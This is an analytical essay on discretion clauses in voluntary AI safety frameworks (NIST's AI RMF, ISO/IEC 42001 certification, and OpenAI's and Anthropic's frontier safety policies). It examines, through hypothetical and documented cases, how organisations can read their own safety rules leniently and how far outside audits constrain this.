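# Discretion clauses in voluntary AI safety frameworks, and whether they let organisations interpret their own rules leniently

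## What a discretion clause is and how to judge its use

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety rules or guidance that an organisation adopts without being legally required to. Government agencies, standards bodies and AI companies all publish these frameworks, and all leave some decisions to the adopter, such as which systems the rules cover, how dangerous is too dangerous, and which protections are good enough. A discretion clause is wording that leaves such a decision to the adopter. An organisation that relies on one is interpreting its own rules, often when a product depends on the decision. It may engage in lenient self-interpretation, which means choosing a less demanding reading when a stricter one was reasonably available. This is hard to prove because a lenient choice and an honest judgement call can look the same from outside.

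### Three families of framework

The best-known government guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which organisations of any size in any sector can tailor in a "profile". The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear. Where no law or sector guideline sets a limit, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST is now revising the document.

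Committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) negotiate standards to consensus, and ISO reviews them every five years. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares ISO's risk standards with company policies. Under the ISO standards, an organisation chooses the "risk criteria" against which it judges its risks. The standards list things to consider when choosing, such as how to measure likelihood and how to combine several risks. Auditors can also certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, under which an organisation records its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability.

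The newest voluntary frameworks are company policies, or frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers explain how they test their most capable models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, are important here. Company policies address AI dangers far more specifically than NIST or ISO do. They also leave the most room for self-interpretation, since the same company writes, applies and can change the text.

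### Thresholds and safeguards

Most company policies require certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability. These safeguards include refusal training, monitoring, restricted access, and protection against theft of the model's files. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and the more dangerous Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first policy included a backstop under which the company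 would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

Capability thresholds describe abilities in words, whereas other industries use numbers. Aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, compared the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A limit on estimated risk, stated as a probability and an amount of harm, would be the most direct, but AI lacks aviation's accident history and well-understood ways of failing. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

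The drawback of this compromise is that somebody has to decide when test results amount to "meaningful" assistance. OpenAI sets warning levels for test scores in advance, but a score above a warning level indicates only that the model may have reached the threshold, so staff still have to decide whether it has.

### What a clause can leave open

Discretion clauses fall into six types, according to the decision they hand over.

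| Type | What the adopter decides | Phrase in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models and releases the rules cover | "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | OpenAI |
| Threshold | Whether a model has reached the danger level | "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | OpenAI |
| Sufficiency | Whether the safeguards are good enough | "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | OpenAI |
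| Timing | When a step falls due | "retains discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations" | OpenAI |
| Exceptions | When a normal requirement gives way | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | OpenAI |
| Amendment | When and how the text changes | "will continually update the RSP as we learn more" | Anthropic |

The exception in the table is a competitor clause, which allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, under stated conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

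Weak wording can turn a requirement of any type into an option. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve company policies and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. They also found that xAI wrote its commitments with "would" in February 2025 but used "may" throughout in August.

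It also matters who holds the discretion. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group rules on doubtful cases of scope, reviews test results and assesses safeguards. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

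### One score, three decisions

A hypothetical case shows how much discretion a threshold clause can leave. A company has a 200-question biology test with a warning level of 60%, and its policy leaves the conclusion to "holistic judgement". A new model answers 124 questions correctly, or 62%. The margin of error on a test of that length is nearly seven points either way, so the model's true level could be 56% or 68%.

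The company could declare the threshold crossed and apply the safeguards. An outsider can check most of this by confirming that the published score is above the published level and seeing whether the safeguards appear.

It could also declare the threshold not crossed. Say that staff go back through the test and find 12 questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data, and that the model got all 12 right. Without them the score is 112 out of 188, or 59.6%. If the company publishes those figures, anyone can redo the division. Nobody outside can tell whether the 12 questions really leaked without seeing the test and the data. It is harder still to know whether staff would have gone looking for bad questions after a score of 58%, or whether they searched as hard for reasons the score might be too low, such as clumsy prompting. (OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a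 lower bound on what a model can do, a principle that would count against this decision.)

The company could also order a deeper study before making any finding. Outsiders can check whether it announced a study and, if it named a date, whether the results arrived, but not whether the study was necessary. A company that holds the model back until the study ends has been cautious, while one that releases it in the meantime has acted as if the threshold were not crossed and put off explaining why.

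OpenAI's real policy lists the same three next steps. It ties "not crossed" to automated tests that stayed below their warning levels. Under that wording, a company with a score of 62% would have to rely on the sentence about holistic judgment to conclude "not crossed".

### Why leave it open at all?

Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards (in the legal sense, not the ISO sense). A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, fixes the answer in advance. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, states the aim and leaves the answer to be decided case by case. Rules are easy to check, but they work badly in situations their drafters did not foresee. Standards handle those situations better, but people have to argue over what they require each time they are applied. The usual advice is to prefer standards where the subject changes quickly or where nobody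 yet knows enough to write a good rule.

Frontier AI seems to fit on both counts. NIST lists the lack of agreed, verifiable ways to measure AI risk among the main obstacles to managing it, and warns that people can oversimplify or game the measures that do exist. On the change-log page for its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports similar difficulties with precise requirements in the first version. One was a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that it could not confidently predict any such buffer with its testing methods. Another was a three-month interval between rounds of testing. Anthropic overran it by three days, judged that the extra time had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is evidence that a precise rule can make testing worse, although it comes from the company whose obligations the change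 loosened.

The objection is that the company interprets its own rules. When a driver and the police disagree about a reasonable speed, a court decides. Under a voluntary framework the company decides, and a strict answer can delay its releases, require expensive safeguards and lose it ground to competitors. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a three-part test of accountability from political theory, which requires that others can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that the same body can impose consequences. A company can meet the first part by publishing, but it can't meet the other two alone. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated company commitments the weakest in institutional design, though these are one author's ratings.

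Anthropic concedes much of this. Its current policy calls for strong arguments that a system is safe instead of prescribing fixed tiers of protection. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge the arguments. For now, it commits to a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

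Immature measurement is a good reason to word a framework loosely, but it does not justify making the organisation that wrote the framework its only judge. Yet loose wording is commonly left without an outside judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised external audits of whether companies comply with their frameworks.

### Five things that people confuse

A loose clause is not evidence that anyone has abused it. Arguments over company policies often run together five different things.

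- Deliberate flexibility: the authors knew they were leaving a decision open. Anthropic states outright that its approach "leaves flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated".
- Accidental ambiguity: the text has two reasonable meanings and the authors intended one. In February 2026 Anthropic described a threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this might mean doubling the pace of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic replied in April that it meant the pace of progress, which is probably the harder level to reach.
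- Lenient reading: the adopter takes the less demanding meaning for a decision of its own that is still pending. Anthropic came close to this in 2024, when it replaced some placeholder tests named in its policy without first amending the policy. It later acknowledged that an ambiguity in the text could be read as requiring an amendment. It also believed the new tests were stronger, so any leniency concerned procedure.
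- Open amendment: the adopter changes the text and does so in public, as Anthropic (2026) did that February when it rewrote the whole policy and published its reasons.
- Plain breach: no reasonable reading of the text fits the conduct. The tests that finished three days late are a small example, one that Anthropic itself listed among its failures to meet the letter of the policy.

The items on the list are not always easy to tell apart. Anthropic admitted that it had missed the testing interval, but also described that interval as ambiguously defined. Under the six-month interval that followed, the same delay would not have been a breach. Whether a delay counts as a breach therefore depends heavily on the wording in force at the time.

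Amendment causes the most trouble, because a company can be entitled to change its policy and still leave people feeling that it broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, though he granted that readers could easily have thought it was binding itself. A commenter on LessWrong, where the piece also appeared, answered that the old text had read as unconditional, which made the move to conditional commitments a massive change. Both claims can be true. Stelling and colleagues suggest keeping a change log with reasons, since without one outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that has learned something from one that has weakened its promises.

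### Questions and findings

Judging a documented case takes five questions.

1. What exactly did the text say on the day of the decision?
2. Which decision was pending: a release, a training run, a report?
3. Which reading or change did the organisation adopt, and who in the organisation chose it?
4. Was a stricter reading reasonably available, one that an informed person could have held before seeing the test results?
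5. Did the organisation disclose its choice, and did it do so before or after acting?

The fifth question applies to an organisation's uncertainty as well as its conclusions. For instance, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the Critical level.

The answers point to one or more of six findings. These findings describe what an organisation did, not why, because there is seldom a public record of its motives.

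- Threshold redefined: the organisation moved the danger level, by a reading or an amendment, when a model was at or near it.
- Commitment postponed: a promised step came later than the original text implied, or has not come.
- Easier path taken: the text allowed several ways to comply and the organisation took the least demanding.
- Breach: the conduct fits no reasonable reading of the text then in force.
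- Strict reading: the organisation held itself to the more demanding meaning although a laxer one was available.
- Not shown: the public evidence does not settle the matter. This is the starting assumption in every case, and a vague clause followed by a convenient decision is not enough to displace it.

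## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

The broadest discretion clause in NIST's framework leaves risk tolerance to the adopter. An adopter can therefore choose an undemanding limit without misreading the text, and it need not disclose that choice to anyone outside the organisation.

### How the framework works

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. NIST describes it as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Its four functions cover different parts of the work:

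- Govern: set up the policies, responsibilities and culture for managing risk.
- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, then make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks found in mapping.
- Manage: decide what to do about those risks and keep watching them.

The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result rather than a method. MAP 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST warns that the contents "do not constitute a checklist" and allows organisations to "select from among the categories and subcategories". A company could therefore apply ten of the 72 subcategories and still be using the framework as NIST intended.

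An organisation can record its choices in a profile. It first writes a current profile, which lists the outcomes it achieves now, and then a target profile, which lists the outcomes it needs. It compares the two to find gaps and writes an action plan to close them. For example, a bank might find that it tests its lending model before launch but never afterwards. If its target profile includes monthly checks, the bank would use its action plan to assign staff and money to them.

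A bank using the framework sets its own target profile and decides which gaps between that target and its current practice to close first. NIST prescribes no template or deadline. If the bank writes a target profile that only describes what it already does, it has no gaps to close.

### What the subcategories leave open

NIST expects risk tolerances to differ with each organisation's priorities and resources, and to change over time. Five subcategories refer to the organisation's tolerance, so the tolerance it sets affects several other decisions.

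GOVERN 1.3 calls for a process to determine "the needed level of risk management activities" based on the organisation's risk tolerance, but the organisation decides how much work that process requires. A high tolerance therefore reduces the amount of checking as well as the standard a system must meet, and an organisation that checks less is less likely to learn that it has underestimated a risk.

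Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". This is a real constraint, since developers should not assess their own work alone, but the "and/or" means that colleagues from another department are enough. The organisation consults outside experts, users and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", and it also decides how often "regular" is.

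Under MEASURE 2.6, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The organisation chooses the tolerance and the safety metrics and judges the demonstration itself, so the limit is less firm than it looks.

In the framework's firmest passage, which is outside the subcategories, NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. For the second, outsiders can often establish whether people are being harmed, but the adopter still judges whether a catastrophic risk is present and when it is safe to resume. The passage resembles the pause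 in Anthropic's first policy, except that Anthropic promised to pause its own work, whereas NIST is only recommending that others do so.

### Two firms and one chatbot

Suppose two online retailers use the same customer-service chatbot. Each handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 2% of them contain a harmful error, such as telling a customer that they can still return a product after the deadline has passed. Each retailer therefore has about 2,000 harmful errors a month.

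The first firm has set its tolerance at 1%, or 1,000 errors a month. The chatbot fails, and the firm sends all questions about refunds to human staff until the supplier can bring the rate down. The second firm has set its tolerance at 5%, or 5,000 errors. Its chatbot passes easily, so the firm documents the remaining errors and keeps using the chatbot. Both firms wrote down a tolerance, tested the chatbot against it and acted on the result, so both can truthfully say that they follow the framework.

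The second firm has not interpreted the rules leniently, because NIST left the decision to the firm. The only limit in the text is that a tolerance should be "reasonable", and NIST doesn't say how to judge that. A critic could well argue that 5% is too high, but that would be a disagreement about how to treat customers, not about what the framework means.

The first firm has more opportunity for lenient self-interpretation, because it has a limit and has just exceeded it. It could raise the tolerance to 3%, on the ground that NIST expects tolerances to change. It could also narrow its definition of a harmful error. If staff had noticed and corrected 1,200 of the 2,000 errors before any customer lost money, the firm could count only the other 800 as harmful. The rate would then be 0.8%, and the chatbot would pass without any change to the software. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact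 thresholds to human judgement, so the text does not rule this out. The firm's dated records would show whether it chose the definition before or after it saw the result, but it has no duty to show them to anyone.

There are good reasons not to set one acceptable error rate for every organisation. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and an error rate measures only likelihood. A rate of 2% may be tolerable in a chatbot that answers questions about store returns but intolerable in one that tells patients what dose of a drug to take. A limit strict enough for the medical chatbot would be stricter than the store needs. NIST also points out that an organisation trying to eliminate every risk may waste resources that it needs for the worst ones.

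None of this justifies keeping the chosen tolerance private. NIST recommends documenting remaining risks and communicating about impacts, and several subcategories call for transparent policies, but it does not ask organisations to publish their tolerances. If the two retailers had to publish theirs, their customers could at least compare 1% with 5%.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST can also write profiles itself, for whole sectors or technologies. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a NIST profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. President Biden called for it in his 2023 executive order on AI. It describes twelve risks, from help with weapons to confident false answers, and suggests actions for many of the framework's subcategories. These actions are far more specific than the subcategories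 but still leave a good deal open to interpretation.

| Action | Suggestion | What the adopter decides |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance and review them before approving deployment | Where the thresholds lie |
| GV-1.3-007 | Plan how to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk" | What is unacceptable, and whether to use the plan |
| GV-1.6-002 | Define any exemptions from the AI inventory for generative AI inside other software | Which systems the inventory omits |
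| MP-5.1-003 | "Consider disclosing" the use of generative AI to end users "in relevant contexts" | Whether, where and how often to disclose |
| MG-1.3-001 | Document trade-offs for risks within tolerance, and mitigate, transfer or avoid risks above it | The tolerance, and which response to use |

The inventory action may matter more than it seems to, because an organisation can't assess a system it has not listed. Much generative AI now reaches offices as a feature of ordinary software, so a wide exemption could exclude most of a company's AI use from the later steps. The company should at least write the exemption into its policies, where an internal auditor can find it.

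The disclosure action is less demanding, because a firm can follow NIST's suggestion by considering whether to tell customers they are talking to a machine, even if it decides not to tell them.

The profile is stricter than the framework in one respect. Under the framework's MANAGE 1.3, an organisation may respond to a high-priority risk by "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" it. The profile removes the option of accepting risks above the organisation's tolerance. The second retailer could still accept its 2%, but the first could not unless it changed its limit or its method of counting.

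Some of the actions would be easy to audit with a yes-or-no question. One is to verify that the people running structured feedback exercises, such as deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, are not directly involved in developing the same model. Another is to have a plan for testing weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities before developing a highly capable model. But NIST lets each organisation decide which actions apply to it.

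The profile is also dated. It covers risks for which there was already evidence in July 2024 and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". On biological weapons, NIST relied on research finding that language models gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine. Two years later, OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. NIST promised to add risks in future revisions, but in June 2026 its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page still pointed readers to the 2024 profile.

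An organisation could treat the exclusion as permission to ignore newer dangers. That would be a lenient reading, because the framework itself calls for organisations to identify and track emergent risks.

### Profiles in preparation

NIST is developing two more profiles, and neither was final when the agency last reported on it. One, the Cyber AI Profile, deals with the cybersecurity risks of AI. It builds on NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and adds priorities for AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a working session that spring on changes to the draft.

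The other profile will cover critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* that it would guide operators towards "specific risk management practices to consider". This wording is as permissive as that of the Generative AI Profile, although the note also refers to "stringent requirements" in these sectors, including predictable behaviour and the ability to fail safely.

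More promisingly, Sheh and Stanley want the profile to help operators tell developers what they require, in a form developers can act on. If a power company wrote its risk tolerance into a purchase contract, it would still have discretion over that limit. But the developer would have to meet a limit set by someone else, and the power company would have a reason to check that it did.

### Changes to the framework since 2025

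Organisations that adopt NIST's framework cannot amend its text the way an AI company can amend its own safety policy. NIST has promised to record every change in a version table and to hold a formal review by 2028. The White House had already called for a revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as "in progress".

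Following the instruction could mean removing or rewriting some outcomes. One of the six categories under Govern covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, where it falls under one of the twelve risks.

These deletions would give adopters little extra latitude, because an organisation could already leave the diversity outcomes out of its profile. The clause on risk tolerance is not on the list of deletions, and it was still in NIST's online text in August.

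On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* By the next day NIST had titled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

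### How organisations use it

There is little public evidence of how adopters use this freedom. It is hard to find well-documented cases of an organisation claiming to follow the framework while doing almost nothing. It is also hard to find audits, enforcement actions or careful surveys that compare such claims with actual practice. In version 1.0, NIST left the measurement of the framework's effectiveness to "future NIST activities" and encouraged users to assess whether their own risk management had improved.

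The framework's design helps to explain the gap. It has no pass mark, so organisations cannot fail it, and unlike ISO/IEC 42001 it offers no certificate that would require an audit. Organisations do not have to publish a profile or state which subcategories they selected. A company could announce the same "alignment" with NIST whether it had worked through all 72 subcategories with outside experts or picked five and assigned them to one employee. Because neither lenient nor strict choices leave a public trace, the lack of documented abuse is not evidence of good conduct.

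It has not been shown that organisations interpret the NIST framework leniently, although it leaves them room to do so and those under commercial pressure have an obvious reason to. NIST itself cautioned that risk management needs accountability and the right incentives to work, and that using the framework alone would not provide them.

Some of those incentives may come from outside. The law firm Crowell, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), expects that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. Some state laws already reward companies for following NIST's framework. A company that relies on the framework in court may have to produce its profile, its risk tolerance and the dates it set them. Those records would show whether it changed its tolerance after seeing a result.

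## ISO/IEC 42001 certification

Unlike NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation seeking certification to let an accredited outside auditor examine its work, and the auditor can refuse the certificate. But the organisation makes several of the most important decisions before the audit, including which of its AI systems the audit will cover.

### What the certificate means

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. An Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has the same text. Like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, the standard covers a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. A conforming organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses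 and treats its risks, audits itself and corrects its failures.

The certificate confirms that this system exists and works as described, not that any model is safe. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Its developer could identify the risk, add a filter, test the filter against its own criteria and have a manager accept the errors that remain. All of that could conform to the standard even if most doctors would consider that error rate far too high. The standard sets no score that a model must reach. Under control A.6.2.4, for example, the developer defines its own testing measures and must "specify criteria for their use".

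The related standards ISO 31000, on risk in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk, contain guidance rather than requirements, so auditors cannot certify a company against them. Their advice can still be demanding. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk standards stress giving risk management enough resources, which most frontier safety frameworks leave vague or omit. But a company can announce that it follows ISO 31000 without an auditor confirming it, much as it can announce "alignment" with NIST.

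### What the adopter decides

Under clause 4.3, the organisation first decides the scope of its management system, meaning its "boundaries and applicability", and writes it down. The scope can be the whole company, one department or one product. If it covers only part of the company, "organization" means that part throughout the standard, and "top management" means the people who run that part. A division head can then set the AI policy that would otherwise come from the chief executive.

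The organisation also writes the risk criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", much as NIST's adopters set their own risk tolerance. The standard mostly constrains method. Repeated assessments must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and designated managers must approve the acceptance of any remaining risk. These rules would make it harder for the retailer that missed its own 1% limit to narrow its definition of a harmful error afterwards, because an auditor could ask to see the earlier assessment. They would not have stopped the other retailer from choosing 5%.

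Controls are measures that keep a risk in check or change it. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine areas, from event logs to relations with suppliers, and an organisation does not have to use them all. It decides which controls its risk treatment plan needs, compares them with Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary, and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one in the Statement of Applicability. It can exclude a control that is unnecessary according to its risk assessment. The organisation also writes that assessment, so if it identifies few risks, it can justify a short list of controls.

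Annex B adds detailed guidance on applying each control, but organisations can modify it and need not justify ignoring it. The main clauses are mandatory for everything in scope. An organisation that excluded control A.5.5, on the societal impacts of AI, would still have to assess the consequences of its systems for society under clause 6.1.4.

### What an auditor can reject

A certifier is usually a private company. A national accreditation body checks that it is competent and impartial, using ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), added rules specific to AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both standards in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

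Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ensure that the client's scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". A client will therefore find it easier to leave out a whole system than an awkward part of one it has chosen to certify. The auditors must also check that the client's risk assessment covers links to anything outside the scope, such as shared servers, and that the client has identified the controls its own assessment shows it needs. If the client withholds source code or data as confidential, and the certifier cannot audit adequately without them, the audit cannot go ahead.

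Auditors record each failure as a major or minor nonconformity. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision on certification. Auditors return at least once a year and reassess the whole system in the third year. The certifier must suspend certification if the client's system persistently or seriously fails.

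ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum qualifications. An auditor needs four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and recent audit experience. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system. One year of AI work is little preparation for questioning a frontier developer's staff, although the team must collectively be competent to cover the scope. To protect the auditors' independence, the certifier may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits.

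Auditors examine only samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. Outsiders can normally get a certificate's scope and status from the certifier on request, but the findings are confidential unless the client releases them. The audit's most serious limit is that neither standard sets a maximum level of acceptable risk. Auditors can object to an assessment that is inconsistent or leaves out a significant risk, but they have much less basis for objecting to a client that consistently applies a high risk tolerance.

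### One certified system out of ten

A hypothetical recruitment company has ten AI systems. Nine do client work such as ranking CVs and scoring interviews. The tenth uses a model bought from a supplier to answer questions from the company's 300 employees about holidays, expenses and parental leave. The company seeks certification only for the tenth. It applies 34 of the 38 controls and gives written reasons for excluding the other four.

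| Excluded control | Company's reason | Likely response from the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A.10.4, customers' needs | Only employees use the assistant | Accept |
| A.5.5, societal impacts | 300 users are too few to affect society | Perhaps accept, but still require the assessment under clause 6.1.4 |
| A.7.6, data preparation | The supplier trained the model | Reject, because staff select and clean the handbook pages that the assistant searches |
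| A.6.2.8, event logs | Logging costs too much | Reject, because the company's risk plan relies on reviewing past answers |

The company adds the last two controls, bringing its total to 36. It might not have to finish the work immediately. *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*, published by the software vendor Aona, includes a sample entry in which logging is live for one chatbot and scheduled for two others, and says that "in progress" is not a failure. If the auditor graded the missing logs as a minor nonconformity, a credible plan to add them would be enough for the certificate. The auditor would check progress on the plan at the next visit, up to a year later.

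So the audit has improved the staff assistant. It may also have had an effect before it began, since Micah, in *AIMS Statement of Applicability*, a help page from the compliance firm Strike Graph, advises companies to exclude a control only if they are confident they can convince their assessor. But nobody has audited the nine systems that help decide who gets a job, except for any links they have with the assistant.

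Clause 4.3 lets the company choose its scope, so the right finding is "easier path taken", not a misreading. Starting small is defensible, since a company can learn on a simple system and apply to extend the certificate later. The company also has a commercial reason to stop there, because clients looking for a CV-ranking tool may see "ISO 42001 certified" on its website and not ask what the certificate covers. The certifier's contract must forbid the company to imply that the certificate extends beyond its scope, but that only helps if somebody notices and complains.

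### Certificates held by AI companies

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, calling it "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Schellman, an American audit firm, issued the certificate. The announcement names no products, offices or functions, and refers readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a support article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and sends users of the consumer plans to a different page. That suggests the certificate covers the commercial products, but leaves unclear whether it covers the consumer app or the training of new models. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register, shows no scope either.

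An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has no criteria for judging whether Anthropic's capability thresholds are in the right place, but a reader could easily conclude from the company's descriptions of its certificate that Schellman had endorsed them. Anthropic's announcement said that the certification "builds on" existing work that included its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its *Voluntary commitments* page describes such certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". Anthropic also obtained its certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 introduced new rules on auditors' AI experience.

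Microsoft has named the products its certification covers. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. The company later added Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI's models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Customers can therefore check whether the product they use is on the list, but a headline about a certified product sounds like a judgement on the product itself.

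Some of IBM's advertising went further and attributed the certification to the models themselves. IBM's page *Granite trust, safety and security* correctly describes the certificate as belonging to the management system for its Granite language models. But Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, called the new models "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification", and IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* quotes a hope that customers will trust an "ISO-certified open-source model". In the trade press, TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* repeated the claim that the models "are ISO 42001 certified".

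These phrases are hard to reconcile with the certifiers' rules. The rules, as NABCB reproduces them, require a certifier to stop its clients from implying that it has certified a product, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. The certifier is supposed to act on misleading references. In this case the certifier was again Schellman, and IBM's announcement quotes Schellman's chief executive alongside an IBM vice-president who speaks of certification "for our flagship Granite models". This suggests that a certifier may not be eager to correct a client's advertising when it also promotes the certifier, but it is not evidence that the audit was weak.

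Other companies offer better models of disclosure. SAP lists its Statement of Applicability on its public website, although the standard only requires organisations to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which audits cover each product. The three audit programmes in its table of enterprise products concern security and privacy, not AI management, but the same format would work well for ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* points to a directory of the firm's clients, which readers can use to check that a certificate exists.

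None of these cases shows that a company deliberately left a dangerous system out of its certification scope. Showing this would require the scope statement, a list of what the company excluded and some evidence of why.

### Evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of its effects, but researchers have studied similar programmes in other industries for decades. One of their main concerns is symbolic adoption, in which a company obtains a certificate or joins a programme without changing much about how it works.

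The best-known warning comes from Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical manufacturers launched in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice, but the programme did not at first require outside audits. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the pollution records of members and non-members in a sample of about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

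This result is more relevant to frontier safety frameworks than to ISO/IEC 42001, because an organisation with an ISO certificate can lose it. An AI company that publishes its own policy has no certifier to satisfy, and neither did members of Responsible Care in those years.

Studies of certified standards are more encouraging, though mixed. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government environmental regulations. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that held ISO 9000 quality certificates and found that certification alone did not guarantee that they followed the standard seriously. How seriously they followed it depended on whether customers cared about it, monitored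 it and were likely to punish failures.

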